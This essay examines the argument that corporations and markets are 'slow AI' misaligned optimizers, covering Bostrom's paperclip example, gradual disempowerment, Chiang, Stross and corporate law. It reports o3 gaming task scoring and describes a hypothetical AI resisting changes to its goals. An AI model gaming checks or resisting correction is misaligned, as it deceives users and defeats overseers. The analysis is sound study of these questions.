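# Are corporations and markets already misaligned optimizers? The "slow AI" argument and the debate over AI disempowerment

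## What does it mean to call a corporation or a market a misaligned optimizer?

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "slow AI", meaning artificial, goal-seeking entities that run on people and paperwork instead of chips. Stross, his fellow writer Ted Chiang and others argue that firms, or capitalism as a whole, already behave the way researchers fear a superintelligent AI would, pursuing a narrow goal at human expense and resisting attempts to correct them. The argument takes its terms from research on AI risk, and they need some explanation before anyone can apply them to a company or a market.

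### Optimizers and the paperclip example

An optimizer is anything that steers outcomes toward some goal or measure, whether or not it has a mind. More exactly, the essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A rough test is to disturb the system and see whether it still heads for the same target. A crew building a house passes, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Moving billiard balls fail, because if someone nudges one, they will probably come to rest somewhere else.

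A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes this test, and so does a growing tree, so "optimizer" is a broad label. Calling a firm an optimizer means only that it keeps heading the same way when a manager quits or a supplier fails, whether or not it is clever or dangerous. The essay grades optimizing systems on measures that include robustness and retargetability. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom is more robust because it can lift the ball over. Retargetability is how small a change would give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers would retarget a robot, while retargeting a tree would require editing the genes in every cell.

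The standard example of a dangerous optimizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It endangers people because its goal leaves them out, not because it is hostile to them.

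It also resists any attempt to change that goal, even without a survival instinct. If the machine foresees that new programming would make it produce staples, it can work out that fewer paperclips would then exist, which is the one outcome it acts to avoid. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more generally that almost any final goal gives a capable agent a reason to stay in existence and to keep that goal, because both make success more likely. The paper allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to honour a deal.

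*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether an AI or a societal system, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. A corporation or market is then misaligned to the extent that it falls short of this. Calling it misaligned also requires saying with whom, since a chemical plant that pays its owners well and fouls a river serves the owners but fails the people downstream. The paper sets aside whether the systems it discusses are ethical or just. A market could give most people most of what they want and still be unjust, and some critics of capitalism care mainly about the injustice.

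### Why knowing what people want is not enough

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system with that skill could work out what people had meant and still not do it. It might use their wishes to predict who will try to switch it off, but those wishes would change what it aims at only if its goal already gave them some weight. Similarly, a casino's managers can know that a regular customer wants to stop gambling and use that knowledge to decide when to send a voucher for a free room.

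The thesis concerns what is possible, so it cannot show that any actual system is like this. There is some direct evidence about AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring of programming tasks. When METR asked about one such plan, the model answered ten times out of ten that it went against the user's intention, though on some other tasks it reliably judged its cheating acceptable. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that this kind of cheating has since become more elaborate, with mixed results on whether more capable models do it more often. None of this is evidence about firms, for which one would need to know what managers understood about a product's harm and what the company did next.

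### Proxies

Systems often end up with the wrong goal because the right one is hard to measure and a measurable stand-in, or proxy, takes its place. In Rogero's examples, AI developers want helpful conversation and working code, but they train models on user ratings and on whether the code passes its tests. The trouble starts when someone optimizes the proxy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gives the example of schools, where teachers teach to the test once test scores become the target, and the scores stop tracking the quality of the education. The rats in the title come from a story that the University of Bonn (2023) retells in presenting the same research. A city paid its rat catchers for each tail they handed in. Soon people saw rats without tails, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

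In the slow AI argument, the proxy is profit. A bakery makes a profit when people pay more for its bread than the bread cost to make, which is usually a fair sign that the bakery is doing something useful. Profit is a poor sign of usefulness when the seller deceives the buyer, or when someone outside the sale bears part of the cost. For shareholders, profit may be the goal itself. It is a proxy for everyone else, who accept profit-seeking because it produces things they want, such as bread.

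The Bonn researchers add that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes the measure away from the underlying goal, but the measure need not become useless. Competition can contribute to proxy failure, but they also count competitive markets among the mechanisms that limit the damage. For example, a bakery that cuts its flour with sawdust may lose its customers to a competitor.

### Corporations, markets and capital

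A corporation is an artificial legal entity that the state creates through a particular kind of agreement. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) writes that a corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and be prosecuted for crimes. Lawyers call this legal personality. A company that owns a warehouse still owns it after all its employees and investors have been replaced. "Firm" is a broader term for any business, including sole traders and partnerships, which may not be separate legal entities.

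Shareholders put money into a corporation, and most corporations give them limited liability, which means they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who buys $1,000 of stock in a company that collapses owing $50 million loses the $1,000, but the creditors ordinarily have no claim on her house. This makes it safer for strangers to pool money in a business they know little about, but it leaves some of the losses with creditors or people the company has injured. Shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which appoints the executives who run the company day to day. Kuipers writes that a for-profit corporation's goal is typically defined in terms of shareholder value, and that the board oversees progress toward it. What the law requires of directors and what managers do in practice are separate questions.

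Kuipers thinks a large corporation is an agent distinct from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He concedes that one can also describe the episode as office politics among Apple's senior managers, but thinks the two descriptions are compatible, much as one can describe a person's decision as a contest between neurons.

A market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers exchange things at prices that move with supply and demand. Unlike a corporation, it has no charter or board, and nobody can sue it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which a person in a rich country can reliably buy because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting from self-interest, have built a system that delivers it. None of them has to plan the whole system. If frost kills part of a harvest, the price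 rises, some drinkers switch to tea, growers elsewhere sell more, and coffee stays on the shelves. In that sense a market recovers from a disturbance, as the building crew does. The state it returns to depends on what people will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues write that markets have no inherent ethical prohibitions, and they give the example of the human trafficking industry, which human demand sustains.

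Capital usually means wealth invested for a return. Marxists also use the word for the social process of investing for a return and reinvesting the proceeds. In ordinary trade, a baker might sell bread to buy shoes for her children, and she has what she wanted once they have shoes. An investor puts £100 into a bakery to take out £110. He starts and ends with money, so his only aim is the extra £10. The same reasoning then applies to the £110, so the process has no built-in stopping point. Marxists abbreviate it as M–C–M′ (money, commodities, more money).

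Capital puts outside pressure on a firm. If a manager is content with modest profits, investors may sell their shares, or a better-funded rival may take the firm's customers. Capital also adds a second flow to the market, the money that determines which firms get to grow.

### Gradual disempowerment

More recently, AI researchers have observed that these institutions serve people fairly well despite their failures, and have asked what keeps them doing so. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could erode both explicit alignment, the control people exert on purpose by voting, buying, striking or regulating, and implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's labour, taxes, cooperation or thought.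 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups this account with others from 2025 and finds that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. The idea of implicit alignment is awkward for the slow AI argument because it implies that a firm or a market could become much less aligned with people while its goal stayed the same.

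### Three claims and three targets

People who compare firms with AI often run together three claims that call for different support.

The comparison claim is that firms resemble misaligned AI because they chase a narrow goal, treat people as means or obstacles, and resist correction. The resemblance holds only in some respects, so each feature has to be checked separately. Resistance to correction, for example, can have different causes. Bostrom's paperclip machine resists because it reasons that a changed goal would mean fewer paperclips. Kuipers traces the survival drive of corporations to Darwinian selection, in which those that accumulate and protect wealth survive. The two may look alike from outside, but a remedy that works on one could have no effect on the other.

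The stronger claim is one of identity, that firms *are* misaligned AI or are already superintelligences. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List defends part of this claim. He defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. He holds that firms meet this definition and can be viewed as a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. To the objection that only the managers have goals, he replies that the best social-scientific theories must treat firms as agents to explain what they do, and that this is a provisional reason to think they are agents. An economist who thinks she can explain a firm entirely through its managers' incentives will deny that theories must treat it as an agent.

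Even if List is right, firms are not necessarily misaligned, since his conditions also cover courts and universities. Nor are firms necessarily superintelligent. Bostrom denied that they are in the paper that introduced his paperclip example, because he thought corporations were too loosely integrated to count as intellects and worse than single humans in many fields. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, grants that corporations come closest to what Bostrom later called collective superintelligence, since they can do enormous tasks by splitting them into human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to discover general relativity.

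The priority claim is that people should worry about firms *instead of* AI. Kuipers, writing in 2012, comes close to it. He opens by stating as a belief, without arguing for it, that the risk of an AI takeover is very small, and then turns to corporations as the artificial agents that people already live with. A likeness between firms and AI can't replace the missing argument, because ranking two dangers requires some idea of how probable and how bad each one is, and of whether attention to one takes anything away from the other. The likeness can even be a reason to worry more about AI, because if people struggle to correct slow organisations made of human beings, they have some reason to expect more trouble from fast ones made of software.

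Each claim also changes depending on whether it is about a single firm, the market, or capital as a process. List's account fits the firm best. He says that a random collection of pedestrians is not an agent, and that when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers. A market looks closer to these cases than to a firm, so there may be no agent that has the bad goals attributed to "the market". The market could still be an optimizer, because that definition doesn't require a mind. How to correct the problem also depends on the target. Shareholders can change what a firm aims at by replacing its board. A market has no board, so a government that wants different results has to change what is profitable, for example with a tax or a ban. If the trouble lies in capital as a process, reforming one firm may only send investors to another.

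The evidence therefore has to match both the claim and the target. Internal memos showing that one company's managers knew of a danger and sold the product anyway are evidence about that company. A critic who blames the market has to show that competition would have forced any other managers to do the same, which such memos do not establish. A critic who blames capital has to show that the pressure for returns also constrains owners, so that a wealthy investor who wanted to stop could change little by stopping.

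## What did Chiang, Stross and others argue?

The two best-known versions of the slow AI argument appeared within two weeks of each other in December 2017, in an essay by Chiang on BuzzFeed News and a talk by Stross at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. On the blog Boing Boing (2017), the writer Cory Doctorow grouped both men with himself as people who think corporations are slow AIs. But Chiang takes the comparison as a reason to doubt that superintelligent AI is a real threat, while Stross uses the history of companies to predict what AI will do.

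### Chiang on projection and insight

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example that Elon Musk gave to a journalist. An AI has the job of picking strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, and in the end it destroys civilization so that it can cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang asks why so many technologists take this seriously when most people find it absurd. His answer goes roughly like this:

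1. The idea of superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems.
2. Technologists nevertheless imagine a machine that pursues one goal and stops at nothing.
3. Tech companies behave that way, or would like to. Every start-up hopes to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.
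4. The technologists have therefore unconsciously modelled the machine on themselves.
5. So their fear, though probably sincere, is no sign of a real threat.

Psychologists call this projection, which means attributing your own traits to others without noticing. Chiang considers a more cynical explanation, that tech companies spread the fear to distract people from the sale of their data to advertisers. He rejects it because, if it were true, Mark Zuckerberg would be giving the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI.

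Chiang also argues that corporations lack insight, a criticism that doesn't depend on worries about AI. He borrows the term from psychology, where it means recognising one's own condition, and uses it more broadly for the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He used to find it odd that the AIs in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could but never did this, until he decided that corporations never do it either. One of his examples of corporate conduct is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

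Chiang concedes that corporations do not operate autonomously and that the humans in charge are presumably capable of insight. But he shifts the fault from the corporation to the market around it. He says capitalism doesn't reward people for using their insight, and even erodes that capacity by requiring them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

Chiang's remedy also looks weak if the market punishes managers who act on insight. He wants companies to have something like the wake-up call that leads a person to reconsider their priorities, and to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. But a wake-up call would not remove the punishment. An Uber executive who cancelled the loans on moral grounds would still have needed another way to find drivers. Regulation could change what is profitable, but Chiang complains that the internet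 has almost none. He suspects that people would rather think about how to make AI friendly than about how to regulate an industry, because thinking about AI is more fun.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which accepts much of the comparison. He says that people at Facebook know offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might be in a similar position. But he doesn't think it follows from this likeness that AI is nothing to fear. He points out that a fusion power plant would work much as a star does, but calling stars the real fusion plants wouldn't show that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant.

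Alexander also distrusts the diagnosis of projection, partly because of his work with patients. When a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may suggest that she is the one who hates them, and then be shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander argues that anyone who looks for resemblances will find them, and he illustrates this by explaining black holes as Einstein's projection. Einstein, a superstar physicist, helps science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, so he imagines stars that suck up everything around them.

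Alexander also objects that the worry about superintelligence did not start in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who he thinks was then living in Chicago. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Chiang's explanation might still be right about Musk, but it can't explain Bostrom's worry, since Bostrom had no start-up whose behavior he could project onto AI.

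Explaining why people hold a belief can sometimes weaken the case for it. If someone fears AI only because Musk does, and Musk fears it only because of how he runs his companies, that person no longer has a good reason to fear it. But anyone can check Bostrom's arguments without knowing anything about his character, so they need a separate answer. Chiang comes closest to giving one when he says that a superintelligence could as easily be a harmless theorem-prover. A commenter on Alexander's post replies that if he cared only about proving theorems and had the power, he would turn other people's atoms into more brain for himself. This is Bostrom's point that very different goals can call for the same means. Chiang also says that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that strawberry fields everywhere are in nobody's interest, including its own. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right,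 an AI that cared only about strawberries could examine its plan and approve of it.

Alexander does not set out these arguments in the post. When readers complained, he pointed to an FAQ he had written on superintelligence and said he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself once Chiang made one. His reply therefore shows that Chiang's inference fails, but not that AI is dangerous.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, writing as komponisto, said that Chiang's subject was capitalism, and that he was claiming only that it is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. On that reading, the essay doesn't argue that AI is safe. Another reader added that the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI are after money, so a society less devoted to profit would also be safer from AI. This defence holds for Chiang's charge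 that companies lack insight. But Chiang also writes that the doomsayers' sincerity doesn't make the threat real, and that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division. His separate reason for not worrying is that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go better than anyone, were no use for physical tasks such as cooking eggs. That was a judgement about the technology of 2017, and anyone relying on it now would need to reassess it.

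Chiang's later versions of the argument depend less on the claim that technologists are projecting. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, particularly how it will use technology against people. His 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", compares AI to the management consultancy, which executives can hire to recommend layoffs they already had in mind and so avoid some of the blame. Chiang adds that even a perfectly obedient AI could do as much harm as a consultancy. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't rely on claims about Musk's psychology or guesses about what a superintelligence would want. However, it doesn't cover AI that endangers its own owners, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would.

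### Stross's forecast

Stross first made the comparison in 2010, with aliens in place of AI. His blog post "Invaders from Mars" tries to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing, and concludes that "we are living in the aftermath of an alien invasion" (reprinted in Futurismic, 2010). As Frase (2010) summarises the explanation in *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation*, the law recognised corporations as persons, and corporations then captured democratic politics through bribery, both open and subtle. Stross describes a corporation as a hive whose members put its goals ahead of their own while they belong to it. The hive seeks growth and profit, and its forms of pain are lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price, which it tries to avoid. It rewards the executives and politicians who go along with it and crushes individuals who resist.

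Stross (2017), who had earlier compared corporations to aliens, describes them as artificial intelligences in *Dude, you broke the future!*. He dates the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Before then, a founder needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He argues that corporations are artificial, pursue goals, and replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells. Each company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars or brewing beer, but without revenue it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger company. Stross calls this instrumental convergence, AI researchers' term for Bostrom's point that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same means. He concludes that all companies share a hidden paperclip goal, which is to generate revenue.

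Stross says that revenue is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal. The comparison doesn't show that companies maximize revenue, because mammals need to breathe but don't try to breathe as much as they can. The threat of bankruptcy forces a brewery to earn enough to pay its bills and avoid being bought. Something else, such as pressure from shareholders, would have to push it to earn as much as possible. Stross's own summary makes companies sound less single-minded than his paperclip language does. He says that real companies have several agendas at once: the overt goal, profit, expansion, and the wishes of whoever is in charge at the time.

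He then explains how companies resist correction. Carmakers usually make money by selling cars, but the industry can also make it by changing the rules. His examples are jaywalking laws, town planning that suits drivers, and the British railway reforms of the 1960s, which closed many branch lines while road building surged. Ernest Marples, the transport minister behind the reforms, made a fortune from his shares in a motorway construction company. Stross says about 1.25 million people die on the roads each year, and he calls those deaths side effects of the drive to sell cars.

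Stross thinks regulation can work, and credits it with seat belts and crumple zones, but he says it commonly fails in two ways. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it, often because the only people who understand the industry have worked in it. His example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, who as head of the US communications regulator had just voted to abolish the net neutrality rules. The other is delay. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company was founded. By then, Uber had spread across the world and subsidised its drivers to put rival firms out of business.

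Stross does not conclude from this that AI is safe because companies are worse. He dismisses the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will suddenly transform the world, as a religious story in disguise, but he does so before he brings up corporations. He expects tools that optimise themselves in ways people can't follow and that resemble a human mind about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. Alexander's point about fusion plants and stars therefore doesn't apply to his argument. Doctorow read the talk as another argument for projection, but the nearest Stross comes to that is calling Musk's alarm "mirror-blind".

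Stross's forecast concerns the software that companies build. In his talk, he says that nobody knew how to pay for the public web in 1995, and websites settled on advertising. Each person has only 168 hours of attention a week, so advertisers gain by learning who people are and what will hold their interest. Threats and horrors hold people's attention, as do things they enjoy. Facebook and Twitter therefore ended up with software that shows people whatever keeps them looking, even a public hanging. Stross expects worse to follow, beginning with political propaganda that uses the same tools to find persuadable voters in close districts and play on their private worries. He calls the problem urgent and admits that he has no answer.

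The web example supports the argument that AI will pursue a company's goal because the company built it to do so. It supports this better than the argument that AI will behave like a company because both are goal-seeking machines, which relies on the likeness alone. Facebook's software held people's attention because attention earned advertising revenue, so it did what its owner wanted. Its behavior is therefore little evidence of what a system would do if its developers lost control of it.

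### Corporations, bureaucracies or capitalism?

Critics of the 2010 post disagreed about whether Stross had blamed the right thing. The economist Paul Krugman, whose reply Futurismic also reprinted, thought Stross had put too little blame on individuals. In the financial crisis, Krugman saw greedy people using corporations to enrich themselves and often ruining the companies in the process, as at the bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. If these corporations had been immortal hives that looked after their own survival, they would presumably have stopped those people.

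Frase liked the post but thought it was really about capitalism. He cites Marx's M–C–M′, in which the capitalist is only the person through whom the money acts. He also quotes the theorist Moishe Postone, for whom domination under capitalism is fundamentally people's subjection to abstract structures that they themselves form. Frase remarks that if people made the aliens, a robot takeover is the better science-fiction comparison. Stross adopted a similar comparison seven years later. If Frase is right, replacing the people Krugman blames should change little.

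Other writers include government institutions as well as capitalism. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that corporations, government bureaus, laboratories and armies are machines made of flesh and blood. Two weeks before Stross's post, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity had already happened and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, it left behind vast, inhuman systems for processing information, which are the market and modern bureaucracy, both public and private. He says that these systems have a "drive" to expand, and he avoids the word "purpose" because it would make them sound too human. In a 2023 article for *The Economist*, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell described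 large language models as a new system of this kind that will work alongside markets and bureaucracies.

If government offices and armies belong on the list, the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. A benefits office that turns away hungry people because they filled in the wrong form treats them as the paperclip machine would, yet makes no profit from doing so. Anyone who blames capitalism in particular needs to show what the profit motive adds.

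### Leggett's three mechanisms

The philosopher Dominic Leggett tries to do this, and he reaches the most extreme conclusion of the group. Leggett (2021), in *Feeding the Beast*, argues that a superintelligence may already exist in the form of the global corporate market. He begins by saying that a computer is whatever turns inputs into outputs by following rules, so it can consist of brass cogs or of people. A market takes in supply and demand, processes them through offers and contracts, and puts out an allocation of goods. A capitalist market also allocates capital, and Leggett thinks three mechanisms make it seek the highest possible return:

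- **Limited liability.** With their losses capped, most shareholders care only about the return. The corporations that pay the best return attract the investment they need to expand.
- **Managers' duties.** The law requires the people running a corporation to put shareholder value first. Anyone who pursues something else, from the shop floor to the chief executive, risks losing their position.
- **Competition for capital.** The corporations that are most ruthless about ignoring everything except return can acquire more capital and grow, while the others fall behind.

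Competition can lead companies to pollute a river even if no one wants it poisoned. Suppose two clothing companies use the same dye works, which poisons a river. One pays for a filter and the other doesn't. The second reports higher profits, and investors who will never see the river or pay for the damage move their money to that company. The directors of the first company may then replace the manager who bought the filter.

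Kuipers disputes the step about managers' duties. He concludes from American case law that a company may legally consider its workers, its neighbours and the environment, as long as it can justify this as serving shareholders' long-term interests. But the argument could hold without a strict legal duty. In the example, the investors would have moved their money even if the law had allowed the filter. The argument does depend on the empirical claims that investors care about little besides return and that competition is strong enough to hurt any company that accepts lower returns.

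The step from a maximising market to a superintelligence is weaker. Leggett argues that the market has the drives Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence. In Leggett's account, it protects itself and its goal by influencing information and by rewarding or punishing politicians, it acquires resources and data, and it has improved its own thinking by developing computers. But Bostrom claimed that a superintelligence would probably have these drives, which doesn't imply that anything with them is a superintelligence. A mafia family also protects itself and gathers resources. Leggett adds that the market coordinates economic activity that no human could plan, but this one ability, though very large, doesn't meet Bostrom's definition.

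Leggett says that the market gives no value to human welfare or human life except where they are necessary for a return on capital. The exception matters because they often are necessary at present, and this dependence is the basis of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

### What the comparison asks people to do

In *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), Tim Maly suggests that the pursuit of profit long matched the goal of improving people's lives closely, though never exactly, and that capitalism may since have "gone feral". If so, two centuries of rising living standards would not show that pursuing profit will keep improving lives. Maly raises this as a question, and answering it would require evidence of where and when the two goals diverged.

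Jeremy Lent, writing for Common Dreams (2017) two weeks before Chiang's essay appeared, thinks people are right to warn about superintelligence but have overlooked the corporation, which he says already does what they fear. He compares the founders of the first corporations to well-meaning software engineers, because the founders limited investors' losses only to encourage risky voyages to Asia. Unlike Chiang, Lent does not treat the danger from corporations as a reason to take AI less seriously.

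Kuipers is the most conciliatory. He thinks the worst people face is subjugation, like that of chickens and dairy cows, and that even this is avoidable. He rules out abolishing corporations, partly because people want to work together on things larger than themselves. He wants a set of rights and responsibilities that would let humans and corporations live together. Its central principle is a version of the Golden Rule, under which corporations should treat people as neighbours whose needs matter, not as instruments or obstacles.

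Enforcement is difficult because society keeps individuals in line partly through shame and guilt, and Kuipers doubts that a corporation can feel either. He hopes that companies which behave responsibly will do better in the long run, so that competition favours them, but he warns that learning by evolution is slow and that many lives are lost along the way. He also suggests that a corporation could draw on the conscience of the people who work in it instead of overriding it. That is close to Chiang's hope for insight, and it depends on having people there. Kuipers imagines a company, perhaps in finance, that has automated away all its workers and even its shareholders, and such a company would have no conscience to draw on.

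## Do firms really pursue profit single-mindedly?

Leggett argues that if managers must put shareholder value first, a company could be legally obliged to do harm whenever harm is profitable. US judges have made statements that support this, but they have seldom enforced the duty in the way his argument requires. Whether companies pursue profit single-mindedly depends more on what shareholders, managers and competitors do than on what a court would order.

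### What directors owe shareholders

The case usually cited for a legal duty to maximise profit is *Dodge v. Ford*. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends because he wanted to employ more people and sell cars more cheaply. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10 percent and had started a rival car company, sued to make the company pay them. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders, and it ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. But the court refused to stop Ford from building a huge new plant, saying that judges are not business experts.

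Lawyers call this reluctance the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder has to overcome that presumption before a judge will ask whether the decision was a good one. In 1968, for example, an Illinois court threw out a shareholder's suit against Philip Wrigley, who ran the Chicago Cubs baseball team and refused to install floodlights. The shareholder argued that night games would earn more money. Wrigley reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood. The court said that a decent neighbourhood might be good for the team in the long run.

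Directors risk losing in court when they openly reject profit as the aim. The website Craigslist ran most of its classified advertisements for free, and its two controlling shareholders wanted to protect that culture from eBay, which had bought 28 percent of the company. They adopted a plan that would dilute the holding of anyone who bought too many shares. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, struck down the plan. He held that the directors of a for-profit company cannot adopt a policy that admittedly aims not to maximise its value for stockholders, but he did not order Craigslist to start charging for advertisements.

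The duty therefore limits the reasons directors can give more than what they can do. A manager who buys a filter to keep dye out of a river can say it will prevent lawsuits, and a court will almost certainly accept that. But she takes a legal risk if she writes to shareholders that the filter will make them poorer and that she is buying it anyway.

People who deny that companies have a duty to maximise profit often cite *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court remarked that modern corporate law does not require companies "to pursue profit at the expense of everything else". The remark is weaker support than it seems, because US company law is mostly state law and the case was not about a shareholder's complaint over lost profit. The Court was deciding whether a family that owned a chain of craft shops could refuse, on religious grounds, to pay for some kinds of contraception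 in its employees' health insurance.

Founders who want firmer protection can set up a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware has offered since 2013 and some AI companies have adopted. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so other people the company harms cannot rely on it in court.

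Leggett's claim comes closest to the truth when a company is for sale. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision, directors who are selling control of a company for cash must seek the best price. Suppose one bidder offers $50 a share and plans to close a plant that employs half a town, while another offers $48 and would keep the plant open. The board may have to accept the $50 bid. The law rarely forces such a choice outside a sale, and directors have no duty to break the law for shareholders. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, a Delaware judge wrote that directors may not run a company illegally, even if they believe that doing so is profitable.

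### Can a firm have goals of its own?

The law treats a company as a person, but that doesn't tell us whether the company itself wants anything. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes a long dispute over this. Contractarians think "the corporation" is shorthand for a web of private arrangements between people, while realists think corporations develop interests and identities of their own. He says the realist view is more popular with theorists and sociologists than with legislators and judges.

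The best-known contractarian statement is *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the classic paper on agency problems, which arise when one person acts on behalf of another. Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction and a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among workers, managers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They think it is a mistake to ask what a firm's goal is. People rarely talk about the wheat market as if it had intentions, and in their view a firm's behavior is likewise the outcome of many people bargaining for what they want.

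Their theory also predicts that firms will fall short of maximum profit. Suppose a chief executive owns 5 percent of her company and spends $1 million of its money on private jet flights. She gets all the comfort but bears only $50,000 of the cost. Shareholders can check her expenses or tie her pay to profit, but checking also costs money, so they will stop before they catch everything. Krugman's picture of executives enriching themselves while their companies collapsed fits this theory well.

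Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit defend the opposing view in *Group Agency* (2011). They try to show that a group's judgements can come apart from those of its members. Suppose a board agrees to close a plant only if the plant is unsafe and repairs would cost more than it earns. Three directors vote as follows:

| | Is the plant unsafe? | Would repairs cost more than it earns? | Should it close? |
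|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each director's own answers are consistent. A board that has to give reasons to a court or a bank must resolve the inconsistency. If it follows its votes on the two reasons, it will close the plant although two of the three directors think it should stay open. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No procedure that treats members equally, and settles every question in the same way from their votes on that question alone, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. They conclude that a group that keeps its judgements consistent over time must sometimes hold views that most of its members reject, and that outsiders will predict it better by treating it as an agent.

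A contractarian can answer that people chose the voting rule and cast the votes, so there is nothing left for a group mind to explain. List and Pettit agree that a group consists only of its members and how they are organised. They claim only that the organisation makes a difference that can't be found by looking at the members' own wishes alone.

This dispute matters less for the slow AI argument than for deciding whom to blame. A group agent need not aim at profit, and a firm that is more like a wheat market than a person could still be an optimizer. But if a firm is only a set of contracts, only individuals can be at fault for what it does.

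### Selection

The economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) how firms could look like profit-maximisers without anyone trying to maximise. Managers don't know the future, and any decision could turn out in many ways, so "maximise profit" is no guide to what they should do. But firms that make losses eventually close, leaving the profitable ones in business, whatever their managers were thinking.

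Alchian compared this to thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving the next day, even though the drivers didn't know which road to take. Alchian thought imitation strengthens the effect, since managers who can't tell why a rival succeeded can still copy what it does.

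The argument supports Leggett's third mechanism, competition for capital, without assuming that anyone is greedy. But Alchian said that survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits. A badly run bakery with no competitors for thirty miles could survive for decades. If ten bakeries share a street and customers care only about price, the minimum profit a bakery needs to survive may be close to the maximum it can earn. How closely firms resemble profit maximisers therefore depends on how quickly weak firms fail and whether the survivors keep the habits that made them successful.

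### DuPont and C8

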